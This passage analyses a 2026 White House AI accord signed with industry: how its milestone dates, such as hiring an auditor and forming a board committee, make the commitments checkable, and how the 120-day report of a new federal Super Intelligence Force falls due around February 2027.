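These dates make the accord easier to check than the White House's vaguer commitments of 2023. In January, outsiders can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. It will be harder for them to judge the auditor's work, because the milestones don't include publishing the findings. The date for the board committee is less firm than the others, since the companies "will aim" to meet it.

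The accord leaves open whether these controls should become law. It states only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). On 4 October, Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.
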